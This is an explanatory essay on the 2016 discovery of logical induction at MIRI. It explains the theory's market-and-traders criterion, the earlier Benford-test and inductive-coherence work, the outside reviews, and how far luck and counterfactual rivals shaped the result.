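# Luck, insight and counterfactual history in the discovery of logical induction

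## Logical induction, and what it means to ask whether it was luck

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published it in September 2016. Garrabrant had the central idea that February, while walking to work. Philosophers and statisticians had worried about the underlying problem since at least 1950, and Critch had not expected a solution of this kind for another decade or more. This raises the question of how much of the discovery was luck, and whether somebody else would have made it. The answer depends on exactly what Garrabrant and the others found, so the theory comes first.

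### Uncertainty about what follows

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, and a person who knows exactly which program it runs. That person can still be unsure of the output, either because the input came from a coin toss they did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and they have not done the calculation. Thinking alone can settle the question about the digit, because the answer follows from the definition of pi, but it cannot settle how the coin landed. Logical uncertainty is the kind the person has about the digit, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

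Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that B is true. In logic, any statement implies a true mathematical statement, so "1+1=2" implies B. Then B must be at least as probable as "1+1=2", which has probability 1. If B is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives B probability 0. Someone who obeys the laws of probability therefore has to be certain whether the digit is a 7 before calculating it, and can't give the answer most people would, which is about 10 per cent.

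An obvious repair is to apply the law only once someone has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano another in 2014. It removes the contradiction, but it leaves open what to believe before there is a proof, which is the position working mathematicians are usually in. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but they had no theory of how far to raise it.

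### Prices, traders and exploitation

Their theory treats probabilities as prices. Every sentence of some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a reasoner gives a sentence probability 0.3 one day, anyone may buy shares in it from the reasoner, or sell them to the reasoner, for 30 cents each that day. Formally, a pricing is a computable function from sentences to rational numbers between 0 and 1, and a market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day.

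A deductive process runs in the background and releases theorems over time. It is a sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the usual example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner could avoid ever being wrong about a theorem by waiting for the process to release it, but the aim is to predict theorems before then.

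A trader is a rule that takes the prices up to and including today's and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The size of its orders must vary continuously with the prices, because the existence proof depends on it. The theory covers only efficiently computable traders, meaning that the time they take to produce their strategy for day n is at most polynomial in n.

To tell whether a trader has beaten the market, we have to value its holdings, but many of its shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the holdings in every world that is still open on day n. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is open on day n if it respects the ordinary meaning of "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, over all days and all open worlds,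 have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and any market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50. A trader buys one share of each, for 80 cents. In every open world exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 20 cents without knowing what the sentence is about. One such trade is not exploitation, but if the reasoner keeps those prices and the trader repeats the purchase every day, the gain after n days is 20n cents in every open world. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep such prices forever. (If the two prices added up to more than a dollar, the trader would sell both.) The criterion does allow any finite number of such mistakes.

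The deductive process plays no part in the 80-cent example, but it matters in another of the paper's examples. That example has two sentences, neither of which arithmetic can prove, although it can prove that at least one of them is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each, for five dollars in all. Once the deductive process releases the theorem that at least one sentence is true, every world in which both are false is ruled out, and the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every remaining world. The trader has then made a profit, even though neither sentence will ever be proved.

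A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains are unbounded and its possible losses are bounded. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100, then with 1,000, and so on. Even if it made money on every round, it would not exploit the market, because the amount it could lose grows without limit.

Logical induction is related to the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published posthumously in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used Dutch books to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. In de Finetti's version, however, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one theorem that the other party doesn't, so anyone who isn't logically omniscient can be exploited. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the requirement in two ways. They limited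 the bookmaker's computing time, and they counted a reasoner as exploitable only if the bookmaker could win an unlimited amount.

Their main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. The proof supplies an algorithm, though one too slow to be practical. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), presents the result as a counterpart to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from observations, which statisticians and computer scientists value even though no computer can run it. Ten years later, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to working mathematicians, still gives the criterion in the same terms: no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

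### Seventeen requirements

Before 2016 it was unclear what would count as solving the problem, and people working on it tended to list properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these properties.

| | Requirement | In plain words | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can carry out the method | Designed in |
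| 2 | Coherence in the limit | Beliefs end up obeying logic and the laws of probability | Follows |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Beliefs roughly respect logical relations before the proofs arrive | Follows |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Lacking anything better, go by how often similar claims are true | Follows |
| 5 | Calibration | About 30 per cent of the claims at 30 per cent are true | Follows |
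| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No certainty without a proof | Follows |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose theorems a program can list | Follows |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Given enough time, match Solomonoff's ideal predictor | Follows |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Follows |
| 10 | Introspection | Know what one believes | Follows |
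| 11 | Self-trust | Expect one's later beliefs to be better than today's | Follows |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice | Designed in |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Approach certainty in a general claim as one sees all its instances | Fails |
| 14 | Efficiency | Fast enough to use | Fails |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Spend computing time on the questions a decision turns on | Fails |
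| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains credit for explaining facts that predate it | Unclear |

They designed the algorithm to meet only the first and twelfth requirements, computability and approximate inexploitability, and then proved that the other ten follow. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property in question, some trader could exploit them. Suppose the price of a sentence swung for ever between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making 20 cents a swing with never more than one share at stake. So a logical inductor's prices have to settle down, which is the first step towards requirement 2.

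Getting ten properties from two is the best evidence that the criterion captures something real, but it deserves some caution. Several of the properties hold only in the limit, or with errors that may take a very long time to shrink, and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that there is room to disagree about how well the algorithm meets them. The number of requirements also varies between sources. The slides Critch used for a talk on the result, Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues' *Logical Induction*, list thirteen. The abridged paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists only the twelve that logical inductors satisfy, which makes the result look better. One of the failures was unavoidable, because no method can meet requirements 1, 2 and 13 together.

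For the historical question, it matters that most of the list is old and that much of it had been public for half a century by 2016. The 2016 paper traces calibration back to Pascal, approximate coherence to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, coherence in the limit to the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964, and the demand about statistical patterns to Leonard Savage in 1967. Hacking asked for a weaker Dutch book condition the same year.

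### Four kinds of luck

A discovery can depend on luck in whom one meets, what one happens to know, when an idea comes, and whether the problem has a clean answer at all. The history of logical induction includes a possible example of each.

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant writes that he "got very lucky" when he described an early proposal to Abram Demski in December 2013. He thought of Demski as a smart person at his local meetup for readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person trying to do the same thing, and the two began to work together. Garrabrant was lucky, but perhaps less so than it sounds, because if only a handful of such people existed, a LessWrong meetup was one of the likelier places to find one.

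Luck in what someone happens to know is harder to spot from outside, because it looks like competence. On the day of the walk to work, Taylor was the first to point out that a continuity argument familiar from other work at MIRI would help to show that the prices they wanted exist. If nobody in the office had known that argument, they would have had a good definition but no theorem, perhaps for a week or perhaps for a year. Whether this counts as luck depends on why they knew the argument. It was preparation if someone learned it to attack this problem, and closer to luck if they knew it from a different project, although a research manager can make such luck more common by putting related projects in the same room.

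The timing of the thought on Garrabrant's walk may be the least informative part of the story, although people find timing the most striking part of such stories. A toy model assumes that a researcher working on a problem has the same chance of the decisive thought every month. Garrabrant had been pursuing his goal for roughly ten months when the thought came. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one wait of ten months is compatible with an average wait of anything from under three months to more than thirty years. The idea's arrival in February 2016, rather than that summer or in 2025, is therefore very weak evidence of how ripe the idea was for discovery. The evidence is weaker still because historians look at this wait only as a result of its having ended well.

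Whether the problem has a clean answer is a different kind of luck, since no choice of colleagues or reading can affect it. MIRI's announcement says that some months earlier the group had made two demands precise: that a reasoner should pick up patterns in what is provable, and that it should pick up statistical patterns in sequences such as the digits of pi. Neither was very hard to meet alone, but the simple algorithms for one seemed quite incompatible with the simple algorithms for the other. The two demands could have turned out to conflict, as requirements 1, 2 and 13 do. But Garrabrant noticed that both follow from a single condition on gamblers, and according to his history, the first construction that met both had basically all the properties in the final paper.

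This last kind of luck matters most for the lessons people draw. In the talk slides by Garrabrant and colleagues, Critch concludes that breaking philosophical questions down into mathematics and grinding through them is more fruitful than he had thought, and that other seemingly unreachable problems might be solvable the same way. That inference is sound if the method produced the result, but much weaker if logical uncertainty happened to have an unusually tidy answer, however skilful everyone was.

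### Would anyone else have found it, how much later, and in what form?

How lucky a group was and what would have happened without it are separate questions. A person can stumble on something that three rivals were about to publish, or work out by patient effort something that nobody else would have looked for. The second, counterfactual question consists of three questions.

A LessWrong thread, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, opens by distinguishing multiple discoveries, which two or more people make independently, from "singular" ones that nobody else was anywhere close to. Rivals close to finding logical induction would prove that it was not singular. An absence of rivals is much weaker evidence that it was, because, as a commenter in the thread points out, it is hard to verify that a discovery was singular unless the world neglected it for a long time afterwards, as it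 did Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. (Even then, several scientists rediscovered Mendel's laws decades later.) MIRI put the paper online about seven months after the walk to work, and from then on anybody interested in the problem could read the answer. Evidence about rivals therefore has to come from those seven months and the years before them, in the form of near misses, meaning earlier work that had most of the pieces.

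Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference in later citations. They conclude that breakthroughs tend to come as multiple discoveries, which supports the sociologist Robert Merton's view that historical context produces discoveries more than individual genius does. This base rate should raise the initial estimate of the chance that someone else would have discovered logical induction, but not by much. Two papers can displace the same older work without containing the same idea. The rate also mostly reflects populated fields, whereas Garrabrant could think of almost nobody besides Demski who was working on his version of the problem.

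For most purposes, how much later someone else would have found logical induction matters more than the easy claim that someone would have found it eventually. The dated record helps because it shows what the group had and lacked at each point, and so which gaps closed in days and which took most of a year. It also helps to check whether the goal was invented after the fact. If the group had written down the two demands before February 2016, the theorem answered an existing question. Critch's surprise is rough evidence too. He was a well-informed insider, and he thought a solution of this sort was at least ten years off for anyone, including MIRI. That forecast was badly wrong, so it is hardly a good estimate of how long the rest of the world would have needed.

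Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question under the names "contingentism" and "inevitabilism". Both terms come from Ian Hacking, who also wanted a weaker Dutch book condition in 1967. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* reports his definition of contingentism as the claim that a field could have developed differently and become just as successful, yet incompatible with the science we have in some non-trivial way. A difference in terminology alone does not count. The definition fits mathematics badly, since two correct theorems cannot contradict each other, but mathematicians could have chosen to define and prove different things. Another team might have found an algorithm that met both of MIRI's demands and stopped there, without a general criterion or a market. Or it might have allowed only traders that run in linear time, which Garrabrant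 and colleagues say would leave the method of induction unchanged. The structure of the theorem is the best evidence of what could have differed, because it separates the parts that any solution needs from those that were a matter of taste, but it does not help in guessing where people would have searched.

Philosophers have not settled their own version of the dispute. Kinzel, surveying the literature in *State of the field*, finds that it is hard even to define the two positions. Inevitabilists have often told their opponents to "put up or shut up", meaning that they should produce the alternative science or drop the claim. Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, objects that this treats inevitability as the default without justification. That objection seems right for a single theorem with a few years of records behind it. Evidence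 is needed both for the claim that others were close to discovering logical induction by 2016 and for the claim that it would still be undiscovered without Garrabrant.

Often only the participants can describe the chance meetings and timing that led to a discovery. Garrabrant is careful in his account of his first ideas from 2013, saying he is not sure how much was already in his head at the time. But he wrote it after the discovery, and people who know how their work turned out remember the steps that led to the result better than those that led nowhere. His memory cannot show whether the problem was unusually tractable. The only real test is to have similar people try similar problems with the same method. A second success would be evidence for the method. Repeated failures would be harder to interpret, because the other problems might be less tractable or the people might have changed.

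## The dated papers and posts before February 2016

Several documents from the summer of 2015 onward provide a useful check on Garrabrant's later account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. That summer he published a series of posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for research of this kind. In October, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues turned the material into a paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015). For the two years before these documents, Garrabrant's history is almost the only source for what happened when.

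Two more papers date from April 2016: *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016). They cover ideas the group had by January, but their remarks about open problems are misleading because the papers came out two months after the walk to work. *Inductive Coherence* says it was not yet clear how to reconcile its framework with the Benford paper's. By Garrabrant's account, he had reconciled the two aims in February, and the group was still unsure whether to make the answer public. In July, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the conference version of the October paper, still described the combination as an important next step. Only the posts and the October preprint are reliable evidence of what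 the group thought was missing.

| Date | Step | Record from before February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Demski publishes his prior | His conference paper |
| June 2013 to mid-2014 | Garrabrant proposes a method, then he and Demski drop it | Posts on the idea, none on the failure |
| August 2014 | Garrabrant proposes the Benford test soon after a visit to MIRI | None until 2015 |
| March 2015 | He finds an algorithm that passes | The October preprint has the algorithm but not the date |
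| From May 2015 | He aims to combine the test with limit coherence | Two open questions in the October preprint |
| July 2015 | He defines inductive coherence | Forum post of 14 August |
| November 2015 | He passes the test with sleeping experts | None |
| December 2015 to January 2016 | He sets a stronger test and passes it | None |

### Limit coherence

In June 2013, Garrabrant started with the problem of how to combine different probabilities for the same event. A reasoner might give one sentence a probability of 20 per cent and another 60, then discover that the two are equivalent and have to settle on one number. From this he built a method for a whole theory, which repeatedly looks for sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to one and adjusts the probabilities if they don't. He conjectured that the probabilities would converge to a particular distribution, and he and Demski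 spent part of 2014 trying to prove it with a local group in Los Angeles. They gave up when they noticed that an observation could sometimes drastically lower a probability in a way that made no sense. Only the later history records this failure, so we can't tell how clearly they understood it at the time.

Demski already had a better method, which builds a complete theory at random. The version in *Inductive Coherence* starts from some axioms and draws computer programs at random, with short programs more likely than long ones. It reads each program's output as a list of sentences. If the list is consistent with everything accepted so far, it adds the sentences to the theory, and otherwise it discards the program. If this process continues forever, it almost surely settles every sentence one way or the other. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

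One change to Demski's 2012 prior was to draw programs that can print many sentences at once. This matters for arithmetic because Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of induction. Soares (2016) explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the original prior treats those axioms independently, so the chance that all of them come out true is zero. But one short program can print the whole list. If it is k bits long, the chance of drawing it first is at least 1 in 2ᵏ, which is small but not zero.

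The resulting distribution is coherent, meaning that every theorem has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up. No computer can produce it, because it contains the answer to every computation that ever finishes. But a computer can approach it by drawing more programs and searching longer for contradictions, so that its estimate for each sentence converges to the right value, a property called limit coherence.

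Limit coherence, however, does not constrain the probabilities at any particular stage. A method could give a theorem probability 0.02 until it finds a proof and 1 from then on, and still be coherent in the limit. For a claim about a computation that is impractical to run, such a method gives no useful estimate until somebody runs the computation.

### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where they discussed the probability that a very late digit of pi is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new problem to the Los Angeles group. When MIRI announced the Benford paper on 30 September 2015, it quoted him on how this problem differed from a common approach, which is to assume logical omniscience and assign probabilities only to sentences that the axioms can't settle. He wanted good probabilities for sentences that the axioms do settle, before anyone has had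 time to work out the answer.

Turning that into a mathematical requirement is surprisingly awkward. Any machine that searches through all proofs will eventually give the right answer to every provable sentence, so it can meet a requirement about the long run simply by waiting. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* solves this by asking harder questions as the machine gets more time. For example, the machine can be given 2ⁿ steps to assign a probability that a particular digit of pi is 5, where the digit's position grows enormously faster than 2ⁿ. These probabilities are then required to converge to 1/10 as n grows.

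The Benford test uses leading digits. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1, and in the long run the share is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. This is because a number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, and the logarithms of the powers of 3 have fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. More generally, Benford's law gives a leading digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast: 3³ = 27, then 3²⁷, which is about 7.6 trillion, then a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and so on. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the tower. A sensible person asked for a quick probability that it is a 1 would say 0.301, and an algorithm passes the test if the probabilities it gives for this sequence converge to that number.

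Garrabrant had first used the Ackermann function, which also grows very fast. A later post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* switched to powers of 3 because powers of 10, which always start with a 1, had been an exception to the rule. The claim that the fast-growing powers of 3 follow Benford's law is a conjecture, though a likely one, and other fast-growing sequences would also work.

Anyone can pass by writing the number 0.301 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalised the test to every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. They defined an irreducible pattern with probability p as a set of sentences, each provable or disprovable, in which no fast program can pick out a subset that is true noticeably more or less often than p. If a program K bits long picks out m sentences, the true fraction among them has to lie within

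c · K · √(log log m) / √m

of p, for some constant c. The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the running average of coin tosses can stray. It is just loose enough that a real coin would stay inside it with probability 1. To pass the generalised test, an algorithm has to converge to p on every irreducible pattern.

### The first algorithm that passed

By the history's account the group failed at this for about six months. One of the failures is on record in Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a post of 22 June. He had tried to adapt Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by weighting programs according to their length. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* also has an easier version of the test, in which the algorithm may know in advance which sentences will count, and an approach like Solomonoff's can pass that. It doesn't pass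 the full test, and Garrabrant called this "surprising and insightful". For the question of rivals it is a useful detail. Solomonoff induction is one of the first tools a theorist in this area would reach for, so another team could easily have lost some months in the same place. (By June 2015 Garrabrant already had an algorithm that worked, so the post describes an old dead end rather than the state of his research.)

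The successful algorithm looks for a reference class. To choose a probability for a sentence, it goes through short programs X that accept the sentence, each of which defines a class of sentences. For each candidate probability P, it uses other short programs Y to pick out subclasses, and counts how many of the sentences that both X and Y accept have turned out true so far. X is penalized if it is long, or if some simple Y picks out a subclass where the frequency of true sentences is far from P. For a given gap between that frequency and P, the penalty grows roughly with the square root of the number of settled sentences. The algorithm returns the P that allows the lowest total penalty when each X is judged by the Y that penalizes it most.

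Suppose P is 0.5 and the sentence is about the leading digit of a huge power of 3. The class of all such sentences is simple, and about 30 per cent of its settled members are true, so the penalty for 0.5 keeps rising. If the pattern is irreducible, the penalty for 0.301 stays bounded for every challenger Y. The proof divides this into two lemmas. The first is that the true p always has a bounded score, and the second is that any P a fixed distance from p eventually has a score above any given bound.

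Garrabrant later described the algorithm as "really hacky and ugly". It gives each sentence only one probability, so Garrabrant and colleagues studied convergence across versions of a sentence with more and more double negations. They showed that these probabilities converge to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. The main problem was that they could not show that the probabilities converge at all for a sentence that the axioms can't settle.

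The October 2015 preprint ends with the questions of whether there is a machine that passes the generalised Benford test and also converges on every sentence, and whether there is one whose limits are coherent. These questions were public four months before the discovery, so the group did not make up the goal afterwards. Anyone who read the preprint to the end knew what to look for, but it contains no market or betting.

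### Why neither method did both jobs

The Benford algorithm assigns a probability to a sentence by counting how often other sentences in the same classes are true. It ignores what the sentence implies, so its probabilities for a sentence and its negation need not add up to one. Demski's prior has the opposite weakness. It rejects a random program whose output contradicts the theory, but it doesn't count how many earlier digits of pi were 7s, so there is no particular reason for it to give a distant digit a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. Averaging the two methods' probabilities wouldn't help, since the average of 0.1 and an arbitrary number is usually not 0.1.

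At a MIRI summer programme in July 2015 Garrabrant set himself an intermediate goal, which he first called uniform coherence and the group later renamed inductive coherence. It concerns sequences of sentences that a program can write out quickly, reaching the nth in a time polynomial in n. For such sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues require three things of the probabilities at stage n:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
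2. If each sentence in a sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence converges.
3. If exactly one of three sentences is provably true for every n, their probabilities tend to a sum of one.

Applying the third condition to a quickly written sequence of theorems, each grouped with two contradictions, shows that the theorems' probabilities must tend to 1, because those of the contradictions tend to 0. This holds even if the length of the nth theorem's shortest proof grows faster than exponentially, so the method must assign high probability to theorems long before it could check them. Limit coherence also follows, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quick to write out.

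A couple of months later Benya Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, showed that the modified version of Demski's prior meets all three conditions. The argument is simplest for theorems. A program that prints the whole sequence of theorems has some fixed length, so every draw has the same small chance of producing it. The number of draws doubles at each stage, so the program is almost certain to be drawn eventually. An earlier draw could exclude it only by contradicting it. But the program prints only theorems, so any program that contradicts it also contradicts the axioms, and a long enough search will find the contradiction.

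Inductive coherence was progress on one part of the problem, because it constrains the probabilities a method assigns before proofs are found. But it does not require the method to recognise statistical patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues gave the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, for which an inductively coherent method need not assign each value a probability of about 10 per cent.

### Sleeping experts and Taylor's lemma

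Garrabrant says he found a much cleaner way to pass the Benford test in November 2015 and presented it at a seminar in Berkeley. His history is the only source for this. The algorithm combines hypotheses that assign probabilities to sentences, and any hypothesis may abstain on any day. In online learning, predictors that can abstain are called sleeping experts. They suit the problem well because a hypothesis about leading digits shouldn't have to assign probabilities to sentences about prime numbers.

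He also noticed a connection with another MIRI project, on reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. In an ordinary Bayesian mixture, a hypothesis gains weight when it gave the truth more probability than the average did and loses weight when it gave less. If it copies the average, its weight doesn't change, which is equivalent to sleeping. But to copy the average it needs access to it, and the average depends partly on what the hypothesis itself predicts. A reflective oracle can handle this circularity. By Garrabrant's account, the group therefore had, by November, a set of predictors that had access to the overall probabilities and could choose when to risk losing weight by departing from them.

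In December he made the Benford test harder, hoping to push it towards limit coherence, and his own algorithm failed the new version. He passed it in January using a lemma that Taylor had proved for something else. He doesn't define the stronger test in the history, but the paper that came out of it is almost certainly the one on unbounded delays, whose acknowledgements credit Taylor with the proof of Lemma 3.

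That paper recasts the problem as online learning. A learner predicts the results of computations one after another and sees each result only when the computation finishes, with delays that keep growing. The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. Garrabrant and colleagues showed with an example that long delays can make regret useless as a measure.

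In the example, forecasters predict one coin toss once, the next toss ten times, the next a hundred times and so on, and they see each result only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 0.5. Scored by squared error, it loses a quarter of a point per prediction, or about 278 points over the 1,111 predictions for the first four coins. A "gambler" who always predicts heads with certainty would lose only 111 points if the first three coins landed tails and the fourth landed heads. If the next coin lands tails, the gambler falls far behind again. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the latest coin always outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so a learner who trusts whoever is ahead will keep following gamblers.

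The remedy is to compare two forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that the result of each is known before the next is made. In the coin example, they then face each coin roughly once, and the gambler can't make up for a bad record with a thousand copies of the same bet. The algorithm, EvOp, scores every pair of forecasters this way and follows the one with the best worst-case score. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that whenever one of the forecasters is optimal given the available observations, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's.

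Taylor's lemma limits the effect of luck. Suppose each term in a random series has an average of zero or less and is at most a times the square root of an allowance fixed beforehand for that term. The chance that the sum of the terms exceeds the sum of the allowances by λ or more is then at most exp(−2λ/a²). A bad forecaster may therefore look better than an optimal one for a while, but the chance of a large lead shrinks exponentially with its size.

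Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged EvOp's limits. Its guarantee holds only if one of the forecasters is optimal, it may take an extremely long time to converge, and its probabilities for a claim and the opposite claim need not add up to one. The proof also assumes random outcomes, whereas the results of computations are fixed. In January 2016, the group therefore had a better method for one half of the problem but no method for both. The paper's gamblers were not clearly a step towards the traders of logical induction, because a good learner has to ignore the gamblers, while a logical inductor has to satisfy the traders. The paper also came out after February, so the word "gamblers" may have come from the later idea.

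### What the group had read

Logical induction later turned out to be close to several older results in online learning, and the reference lists give some idea of what the group knew of them. The October 2015 preprint cites nothing from that field. Its references are mostly on probability and logic and on algorithmic randomness, the study of what makes a fixed sequence random. The 2016 conference version adds Vladimir Vovk's *Aggregating Strategies* (1990), on predicting nearly as well as the best of a set of advisers, and a 2002 paper by Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich on delayed feedback. In the paper on unbounded delays, well over half of the 25 references are to online learning. They include Vovk again, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, and several papers on delays.

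So the group seems to have learned the field's literature within about six months, starting in the autumn of 2015, which fits Garrabrant's date for the sleeping-experts algorithm. But people can know a subject without citing it. The paper on delays cites none of the standard papers on sleeping experts, even though it lets its forecasters abstain and Garrabrant, by his account, had been using sleeping experts for months. It also cites nothing on defensive forecasting, a method of choosing forecasts so that a given continuous betting strategy can't gain from them. That omission would be stronger evidence that the group didn't know the method if the paper's citations were otherwise complete.

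### What outsiders thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was deciding whether to fund MIRI and asked outside experts and its own technical advisers to review some of MIRI's recent papers. Two external reviewers and one adviser reviewed each of the two April papers. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) is therefore a rare record of what experts outside MIRI thought of the components of logical induction shortly before anyone published the full result.

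Neither external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was impressed. One did not find the results particularly interesting, and objected that the algorithm needed doubly exponential time, that a decision maker could not tell how close an early estimate was to its limit, and that it wasn't clear why the properties in the paper were the right ones. This reviewer called its authors "smart guys", "but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The other wanted a natural example in which the new method did better than older ones, and pointed to a relevant line of work on proof complexity that the paper did not cite.

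The paper on delays got worse reviews. One external reviewer found gaps in the proofs, probably repairable, and asked why the paper didn't use the simplest standard method, which averages the experts with weights that shrink exponentially as their losses grow. Soares replied that this method fails on the coin example, and conceded that the notation was odder than it needed to be, explaining that "we aren't natives to this subfield". Taylor posted clarifications of the proof. The other external reviewer did not expect the work to lead to anything significant.

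Open Philanthropy also asked how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. For the paper on delays, one external reviewer thought a specialist could do it in a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct proof. The other said that any competent graduate student would need "a day or two". Estimates like these tend to be low, because a result looks easier after reading it, and they leave out the time it takes to think of the question. Even with a generous correction, they suggest that technical difficulty did not keep other people away. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* knew of nobody doing anything quite like it. Plenty of specialists could have built at least one of the parts if they had had a reason to.

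Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own, but he was interested in the clash between the simple methods for the two aims. He wrote those comments in September 2016, after the theorem was finished, so they are weak evidence of foresight. His predictions from before the reviews are somewhat better evidence. He had put a 20 per cent chance on a favourable external review of *Inductive Coherence* and an 8 per cent chance on a favourable review of the other paper, and had told Open Philanthropy that he counted the two as a single result. But by then he almost certainly knew how they fitted together, because Garrabrant had told everyone in the office in February.

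One of Open Philanthropy's advisers, who had no such advantage, was unenthusiastic about *Inductive Coherence* but remarked that it was perhaps more interesting that MIRI had another notion of good reasoning and was finding the two hard to reconcile. The adviser wrote, "I could imagine that panning out".

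## What the participants say about the discovery

Garrabrant had already reconciled the two notions of good reasoning when Open Philanthropy's adviser wrote that, if the dates in his own account are right. He wrote that account, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, because people kept asking him how the discovery had happened. It is the only known step-by-step account by anyone involved, and it covers the decisive month in two short paragraphs.

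### The day in February

While walking to work, Garrabrant noticed what he calls the "linchpin". He imagined a gambler who starts with a finite amount of money, sees the probabilities each day, and bets only when they want to. His condition was that no such gambler can reach infinite returns. He saw that the Benford test and limit coherence are both special cases of this condition, because one type of gambler can exploit a market that fails the Benford test and another can exploit a market that isn't coherent in the limit.

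He doesn't spell out the two gamblers, but the proofs by Garrabrant and colleagues contain an example of each. Suppose a market keeps charging 20 cents for the claim that some huge power of 3 begins with a 1, although about 30 per cent of such claims are true. A gambler buys one share at a time, waiting for the deductive process to settle each claim before buying the next. After a thousand purchases the gambler has spent $200 and collected about $301. The wait limits how much is at stake at any moment. The gambler can also rely on the 30 per cent rate, because the test covers only sequences that look random to fast programs.

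Suppose the prices settle at 20 cents for "this digit is a 3", 20 cents for "this digit is a 4", and 30 cents for "this digit is a 3 or a 4". Another gambler sells one share of each of the first two claims for a total of 40 cents and buys one share of the third for 30. The payouts cancel whatever the digit is, so the gambler keeps 10 cents, then does the same the next day. This gambler has to know that a digit can't be both a 3 and a 4, but doesn't need to know how often digits are 3s. The one betting on powers of 3 needs that frequency and hardly any logic. Each of Garrabrant's earlier methods had protected its probabilities against only one of these kinds of gambler. Once both requirements took the same form, he could ask for a single set of prices that neither gambler could beat.

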